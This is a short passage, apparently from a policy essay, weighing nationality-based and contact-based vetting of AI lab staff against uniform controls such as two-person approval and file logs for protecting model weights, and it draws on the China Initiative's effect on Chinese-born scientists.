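The case against both nationality bans and contact-based vetting draws on the China Initiative, which had no formal rule about ethnicity but still made many innocent Chinese-born scientists afraid to work. Asian American civil-rights groups later opposed attempts in Congress to revive it. If labs took this lesson to its limit, they would rely only on controls that treat all staff alike, such as two-person approval and file logs. These could protect model weights fairly well, but a lab that never asked about foreign ties would have to trust everyone who knows its training methods.
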